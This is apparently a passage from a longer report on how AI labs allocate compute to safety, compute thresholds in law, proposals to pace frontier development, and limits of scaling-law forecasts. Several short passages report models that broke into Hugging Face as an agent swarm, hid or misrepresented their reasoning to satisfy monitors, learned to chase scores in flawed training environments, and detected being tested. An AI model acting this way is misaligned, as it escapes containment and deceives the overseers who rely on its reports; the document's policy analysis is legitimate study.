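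People have tried to fill the gap with indirect measures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected the titles of the labs' publications and had a language model judge which were about safety. But labs also use their websites to promote themselves, and a safety paper may take a hundredth of the compute of a new model that the lab never writes about. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted staff instead and estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. Headcount doesn't measure how much compute they use, either.

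Even a lab that wanted to report honestly how much compute it uses for safety would have to decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capabilities, because companies could otherwise relabel their ordinary work as safety. A lab that reports its own figure has an incentive to count those cases as safety.

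*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models taking extra compute for safety research from either customers or capability research. Taking chips from customers leaves new capabilities on schedule. Taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it leaves the world exposed to each level of risk for longer and makes customers wait for better models. In a baseline case with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking chips from customers, mostly early on, cut the chance to 51%. In a case that started at 25%, the chance fell to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

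Nobody has measured how quickly safety research produces benefits, so these numbers rest on an assumption, and the comparison between sources of chips is more useful than the percentages. In this model, a lab often loses less by taking chips from serving customers than from capability research, although people usually picture safety and capability researchers competing for them. But the chips that serve customers are the hardest to give up for a lab that needs revenue to pay for its compute.

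### What safeguards cost

According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had begun monitoring its riskiest work with a system that added about 20% to the compute this work needed. It promised not to bill customers for the monitoring. The share of OpenAI's total compute this takes depends on how much work the system covers. If that work used a quarter of the company's compute, monitoring would take another 5%, or about 85,000 H100-equivalents based on its late-2025 stock. That would be four times the 2023 pledge, and OpenAI could otherwise have used this compute to run experiments or serve customers.

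OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It did this after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after tests on 7 August in which it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own rules. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to deal with climate change later, and suspected that such a company would always wait for more proof. The pause was short, but it counts against the strongest version of that suspicion.

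Revenue alone also does not easily explain which lab slowed down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra, even though it was losing far more money than Anthropic and so should have been more reluctant to wait. Anthropic, meanwhile, said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The pressure to sell was easier to see two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to list their shares. OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly and limit only the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Anthropic updated its models after customers complained about their cost and about refusals of legitimate requests. Safeguards can therefore reduce a lab's sales even when they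 use very little compute.

Safety testing also takes time. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of the tests. The people who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition for the shorter schedule, since a rival may release first while a lab is still testing. That is more plausible than a shortage of chips, because testing probably takes little compute compared with a training run.

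### Competition, management and contracts

High compute bills do not seem to be the main reason for weak safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral, a French company with far less compute than the American labs, came last, and DeepSeek had built its best-known models without outside investors. OpenAI, which had the most compute and enormous losses, came first for risk assessment. Reviewers' grades are a rough measure and the index covers only a handful of companies, but the ranking suggests that managers' attitudes matter a good deal.

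Competition can also weaken safeguards when compute is not a factor. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute in which Anthropic had refused on safety grounds. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. There is also no sign that a lack of compute led OpenAI to dissolve its mission alignment team in February 2026. The team's job, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

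By late 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two labs. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models in-house, and some people thought the labs should stop training new ones. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety.

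Mills' sources were anonymous and described a fear about future decisions. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who gave up his equity when he left Anthropic in September after four months, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its rivals. He expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. Both labs told Mills they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI had adopted requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had postponed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is true, since the models that broke out in the summer were internal.

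These employees mostly describe technical problems that more chips would not solve, but compute makes their advice more expensive to follow. Anthropic has about $441 billion of compute contracts that it can't cancel, which it signed expecting to sell ever better models. If it kept its best model in-house for a year, it would still have to pay for the chips, and any competitor that released a similar model could take its customers.

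## Training-compute thresholds and proposals to pace development

Each frontier lab would lose less by being cautious if a law made all of them take the same precautions. Lawmakers have to decide which models such a law covers, and since 2023 most have chosen them by the number of operations used to train them.

### Why lawmakers count operations

A training-compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy imposes duties. Developers can estimate their compute before they start, using only the planned size of the model and its dataset (C ≈ 6ND). An inspector can later check the figure against records of how many chips ran and for how long. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP leaves out universities and nearly all start-ups because they cannot afford runs that large. At 40% utilisation, such a run takes about 69 million H100-hours, which costs roughly $100 million to $210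 million at $1.50 to $3 an hour.

A test of dangerous abilities can't replace a training-compute threshold, because nobody can run the test until a model exists. But compute is only a proxy for those abilities, and it works only as long as larger training runs produce more capable models.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
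| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new frontier model; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Enacted |

Models above the EU's threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk, but a developer can argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law's compute count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that the law sets no safety standards of its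 own. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. No reliable count exists above 10^26, because labs keep their figures secret. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that many had used far less. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above 10^26. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer under SB 53, but the reports due at release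 cover only models that are themselves above the threshold.

The labs have also used compute to decide when to run safety tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of that December required them at every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for every sixfold increase. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, so a lab that doubled both would have to test again under Anthropic's rule. This measure avoids the main weakness of the legal thresholds, but each lab has to estimate its own efficiency gain, and these estimates vary enormously with the baseline.

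### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in October 2023, when the US executive order set its threshold at that level, could be matched with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. The compute needed would fall tenfold every 2.1 years while the threshold stayed the same.

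Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. At 3× a year, that would return the threshold to about where it stood in spring 2024, and lawmakers would have to lower it again in 2028. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs only $10 million to $21 million, so the lower threshold would also cover many more developers, though a revenue test could exempt the small ones. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

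Erosion matters even more for a cap, which forbids larger runs altogether. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters assume the same threefold yearly gain and conclude that the agreement would also have to ban research on better algorithms, which they admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

If most efficiency gains need scale, however, a cap on training runs also slows those gains. Forethought calculates that between 2017 and 2025 algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew along its actual path, but only every 13 months for runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Doubling every 13 months is about 1.9× a year, while the small-scale comparisons of GPT-2-style training gave roughly 1.5×. The table shows how much present-day compute a run at the 10^24 FLOP cap would be equivalent to at each rate.

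| Efficiency gain per year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to match Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 5.7 years |
| 1.9× | 6.9 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 9.7 years |
| 1.5× | 3.4 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 15 years |

Forethought infers that a hard cap would stay effective for longer than people have assumed, which weakens the case for banning research. Even 1.9× may overstate future progress, because nearly all of the gain at 10^18 FLOP came from the switch to the Transformer, which can't happen twice. But Forethought also cautions that the cap could lose its effect sooner, because if each level of compute has its own stock of useful methods, the past is a poor guide to how many remain at the level of the cap.

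The same reasoning counts against plans that slow algorithmic progress while letting compute grow. One such plan, *AI 2040*, which Forethought also discusses, would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Forethought expects this to fail, because larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice and make new ones feasible. Both inferences assume that reinforcement learning also depends on scale, which is still unproven.

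Anthropic's disclosure complicates the case for compute caps. If Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier in 2026, they would have beaten Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its compute, within about a year and a half. That would fit a compute-efficiency gain of 3× a year or more far better than one of 1.5×. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run. He and McCandlish led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws.

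But Anthropic made these gains while its total compute was growing very fast. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Forethought's inference is about a world where compute has stopped growing. A cap on single runs would therefore probably achieve little if labs could keep buying chips for everything else. The cap might stay effective for many years if it were combined with a limit on total compute.

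Some proposed international agreements would let researchers publish their algorithms freely because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. backslashN raises the concern that frontier models now take too little compute to train for this to work. At 40% utilisation, about 32,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in three months. Those chips would amount to 0.2% of the computing power of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

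### Amodei's plan

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of capability growth so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He argues that extra time would have been of little use in 2023, because models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, so he thinks even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

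The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Labs give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, placing evaluators inside the lab, much as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. These evaluators can examine how a lab trains its models as well as the finished models, and they may hear about incidents the company would rather not publish. But they can only check a lab against an agreed standard, and Zvi Mowshowitz complained in Don't Worry About the Vase at the end of November that Anthropic still hadn't named a concrete metric.

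At about the same time, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on securing its model weights. Amodei also suggested a cooling-off period, in which a lab waits some days before using a new model for capability research. This would be fairly easy to check from internal records and would slow each round of AI-assisted research by a known amount, but a lab could make up some of the time by taking larger steps.

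### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs add to such commitments "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Labs would not exceed a limit until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Loss has advantages for this purpose. It sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as most benchmarks do. A lab can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives some warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit stays as strict when methods improve, because a more efficient lab reaches it sooner.

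Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. If the loss fell by 0.156 a year, the pace Cotra and Denain estimate for 2026, OpenAI would enter that range after two and a half months and leave it after four. Labs would therefore have very little time to agree on a limit and a milestone.

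The labs would also need a common scale for measuring loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one lab splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the labs would still have to use the same text. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, which it can hardly share with competitors. Outside evaluators could keep a secret test set and run it inside each lab. Mowshowitz suggests starting with a simpler comparison, between each lab's models and its own earlier ones, but that can't establish a common limit.

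### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The table combines OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 reports both.

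| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. This gap in coverage may be growing. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, thinks reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining on balance. His example is Beam, a model pretrained on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks. The loss would reflect only the pretraining, which was less than 40% of that chip time.

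Kaplan also expects labs to manipulate the loss once it matters. Developers make many technical choices that can worsen the loss without making the finished model worse, and customers don't pay for a low loss. In contrast, a lab that wanted a low capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie, and evaluators could catch the lie. The objection to using loss is less serious if evaluators see the whole training process, but they would then have to judge why a lab had made each choice, and a single number was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

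The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in one can teach a model to pursue its score instead of the task. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic's larger models also did better in automated tests for misaligned behaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better.

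Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. Stronger pretraining is also risky because it lets models do more reasoning that never appears in their written steps. Kaplan concedes this but replies that the models used to monitor them also improve. The objection to limiting loss alone is more convincing than the claim that stronger pretraining is safer.

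Kaplan also has a stake in the question, since on a naive comparison Anthropic's models would seem closest to a common loss limit. He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and also measuring overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators, which OpenAI has also promised to accept, would test models that the labs use only internally. These measures cover much more than loss alone, but a lab that has to track several measures has more room to argue that it hasn't reached the limit. Benchmarks also miss abilities that nobody has tested, which is why Pachocki chose loss.

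### Moving compute out of capability research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes limiting how labs use their chips rather than what their models can do. Each lab would log all its computing jobs and sort them into categories such as serving customers, safety work and capability research. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In one illustration, pacing cuts capability research from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers.

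This plan has a commercial attraction that the others lack, because a lab short of chips could sell much of the compute it gave up. It also covers experiments, pretraining and reinforcement learning together, so labs gain nothing by moving work from one stage of training to another.

Cutting the share of compute used for capability research from 66% to 20% leaves 30% of the original research compute. With equal weights in the earlier research formula, this would reduce the research input to 47% of its original level if compute and effort are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), or to 60% if they are good substitutes (σ = 2). The real reduction would be larger, because the agents that do much of the research run on the same chips. But a limit on the share doesn't limit the total, so if a lab's compute kept growing 3× to 4× a year, its compute for capability research would return to the original amount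 in 10 to 13 months. A lasting slowdown would need a falling share or a limit on the total.

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method couldn't verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to get around it. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. Auditors would struggle most with compute outside the company and with work that could count as either safety or capabilities. They would also miss researchers getting better at choosing experiments, which needs no extra chips.

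California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill, SB 27, on 7 December. It would limit the share of compute that goes to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and require a delay before labs use new models for research, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law that would block state rules on model development for three years, so SB 27 could lose its force soon after passing.

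### Incumbents, verification and China

Critics doubt that the leading companies should design the limits, because a company that is ahead has an interest in rules that preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably.

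Whether pacing keeps the leader ahead depends on the rule. The leader stays ahead if every lab may improve by the same amount each year, but a fixed ceiling stops the leader first and lets others catch up. McCandlish makes a similar point about the 10^25 threshold. Anthropic expects that threshold to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains more efficiently. Karpf's demand that companies not police themselves is compatible with legislation, which Amodei now supports. Labs can't easily agree on limits by themselves because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei accepts that some coordination would need government support.

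Outsiders can find traces of the chips and electricity a lab uses, but these are becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Loss, capability scores and the division of compute are better guides, but only someone inside the company can check them. SB 53 already directs the state to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. That preference favours compute, despite its faults. Embedded evaluators could make the other measures usable, provided they have enough access and don't depend on the lab's goodwill.

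One objection to a slowdown is that China could catch up, which limits how long it can last. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The plan is to slow down within the American lead, keep export controls on chips and talk to China about safety. If that lead is shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, American labs would need Chinese labs to slow down too, or would have to settle for a shorter delay. Export controls can lengthen the lead by limiting how many experiments Chinese labs can run, but they can hardly keep a large country from assembling the 32,000 H100s that a training run of 10^26 FLOP requires. A rival that stole model weights could skip the training run, so the security work during Anthropic's six-week delay also helps protect the American lead.

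## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

Kaplan opposes a limit on pretraining loss, but he recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Hardly anyone outside a lab cares about the loss itself, though. A government wants to know whether next year's models could attack a power grid, and an investor wants to know what customers will pay for them. Someone trying to forecast a model that doesn't exist yet could be asking about any of four things:

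1. Its loss. OpenAI has forecast this almost exactly from runs thousands of times smaller.
2. Its average score on many benchmarks. This follows the loss fairly well among models that developers train in the same way, and much less well once training methods change.
3. A particular skill, such as adding three-digit numbers or finding a flaw in a program. A skill can stay near zero over a wide range of compute and then improve quickly.
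4. Its usefulness in the world, which also depends on its reliability, its price and what people try to do with it. No scaling law covers this.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful prediction from a scaling law. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the team predicted its final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, without using any results from the run itself. They trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, fitted a power law plus a constant to their losses, and extended the curve. GPT-4's final loss was almost exactly on the curve. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, the largest of the smaller models used no more than about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-2.

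OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a coding test in which a model writes short Python functions. This time it extrapolated from models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate. The forecast was accurate for the one group OpenAI charted, which had 23 problems. Forecasts for the other groups were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

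This method works only if small models sometimes solve a problem, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It therefore can't be used on the problems that would reveal a new ability. OpenAI admitted that some abilities were still hard to predict, and gave the example of "hindsight neglect", an entry in a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In this task, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of its outcome. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

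OpenAI did not publish advance forecasts of the exam results that attracted the most attention, such as GPT-4's score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. It published its successful forecasts only after it had the results, so outsiders can't tell whether other forecasts failed.

### What ten times more compute does to the loss

Under the DeepMind formula, with the constants corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues, loss falls slowly as compute grows. Training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If a lab uses ten times as much and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The penalty for limited model size then shrinks by a factor of 3.2^0.35, or about 1.5, and the penalty for limited data shrinks by about the same factor.

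| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.97 |
| 10× | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.104 | 1.92 |
| 100× | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.069 | 1.89 |
| 1,000× | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.046 | 1.86 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, and halving that loss takes roughly 50 times the compute. The total loss falls by less than 3% in the first step. The last row represents slightly more compute than Grok 4's training run, although Grok 4's actual loss would differ because xAI used different methods and text.

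### Whether these returns are poor

Toby Ord argued in January 2025 that the returns on additional compute are extremely poor and that the usual charts hide this by using logarithmic axes. In the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, loss falls as compute to the power of 0.05, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Ord points out that practical algorithms seldom need resources that grow faster than the cube of what they deliver, while here resources grow as the 20th power. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes that quotes OpenAI's developers, they deliberately made jumps of roughly this size, treating each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase. Ord thinks that in any other area of life, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

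Ord adds that better algorithms only divide the compute required by a constant, without changing the shape of the curve. Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues count against this. On their fitted curves, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and 1,700 times as much with a Transformer. Both are far above the 50 times from DeepMind's formula, so the multiple depends heavily on the models and on the irreducible loss that researchers assume.

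Ord's figure of a million comes from a formula with no floor on the loss. With a floor of 1.82, Chinchilla's total loss of 1.97 could never be halved, so the returns to scaling look hopeless by that measure. Halving the reducible loss, the part above the floor, is possible but takes a lot of compute. Neither measure is enough to judge the returns, because nobody knows how much better a model with half the loss would be.

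The usual reply to Ord is that small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, attributes this to compression, reasoning that a model that predicts unseen text better has found more of the structure behind it. Another reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which depend on spelling, grammar or common phrases that small models already predict well. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a piece of reasoning, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average falls by only 0.022. That happens to be how much the loss of OpenAI's models fell in a typical year from 2022 through 2025, according to Cotra and Denain.

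OpenAI's figures are consistent with the reply. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. But these models also differed in their later training, so the fall in loss can't explain all the improvement.

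Ord accepts that each new GPT was visibly better. He thinks the labs had good reason to keep spending, because they could still afford much larger runs and a system that replaced most human labour would be worth far more than it cost. He and his critics disagree less about the facts than about whether to judge scaling by its cost or its benefit. But if the reply is right that a tiny fall in loss can accompany an important new ability, even a perfect forecast of the loss gives little warning of that ability.

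### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how a model's loss can fall predictably with scale while specific abilities appear abruptly. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with up to 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of answers right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. All the models had trained on the same amount of text, so the step from 8% to 80% took about 13 times the compute, while the loss fell smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues worried that predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models whose specific abilities nobody can foresee. Because users can type in anything, developers also keep discovering abilities and harmful outputs after release.

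Later in 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected dozens of such cases. Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, but Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, scored above chance. A forecaster looking at GPT-3's results might reasonably have concluded that scale did not help with this task.

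Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps result from researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the expected score for an answer of n tokens is p^n.

| Chance of getting each token right | Score with 5-token answers | Score with 100-token answers |
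|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0% |
| 70% | 17% | 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

The model improves steadily down the first column, but on long answers it appears to make no progress and then suddenly get almost everything right. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jump became a smooth curve. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct multiple-choice option highest. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more strictly.

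This is a good explanation of many jumps, and forecasters can act on it by finding a smoother measure and testing small models on enough questions to detect rare successes, roughly as OpenAI did in its HumanEval forecast. But strict metrics are often the ones that matter. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, and a program that attacks a power grid either works or doesn't. A smooth measure helps only if forecasters have thought of the skill beforehand and know what score would make it practical. Multiple-choice scores are harder still to predict, because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer, which the loss doesn't capture.

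Research in 2025 gave some further reasons to doubt that scaling laws can reliably predict performance on specific tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined published results and found that a simple scaling law fitted task performance in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small Transformers many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, a model usually either learned the skill or failed, with few results in between. The chance of success rose gradually with model size, but any single series of models could show a sudden jump. This matters for frontier labs, which can afford to train their largest model only once.

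The mathematical results of 2026 are an example. In Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who observed that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The results followed a steep fall in loss, but no one could have told from OpenAI's curve that they would appear at a loss of 0.76 rather than 0.80 or 0.70.

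### Two models with the same loss

Reinforcement learning made loss a less reliable predictor of benchmark scores. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, although their losses were nearly identical. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored between them.

The gap does not depend on Anthropic's version of the index. Epoch AI puts o3 slightly lower, at 147, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses a different scale, ranks the three models in the same order, with GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and o3 at 2.51.

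That index assumes that one number describes a model's capability, C, and another describes a benchmark's difficulty, D. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope, α, measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If GPT-4o scores 50% on a benchmark, the gap of 0.74 between it and o3 on the index implies that o3 would score 68% if the slope is 1 and 90% if it is 3. A gap on the index therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in performance. To relate the index to real tasks, Anson Ho and colleagues matched it to METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when a model can complete it with a given success rate. In their fit, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to tasks about 15 times longer.

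*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a very low loss must have learned a great deal, but one with a high loss may still be strong for other reasons. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but could still be arbitrarily capable.

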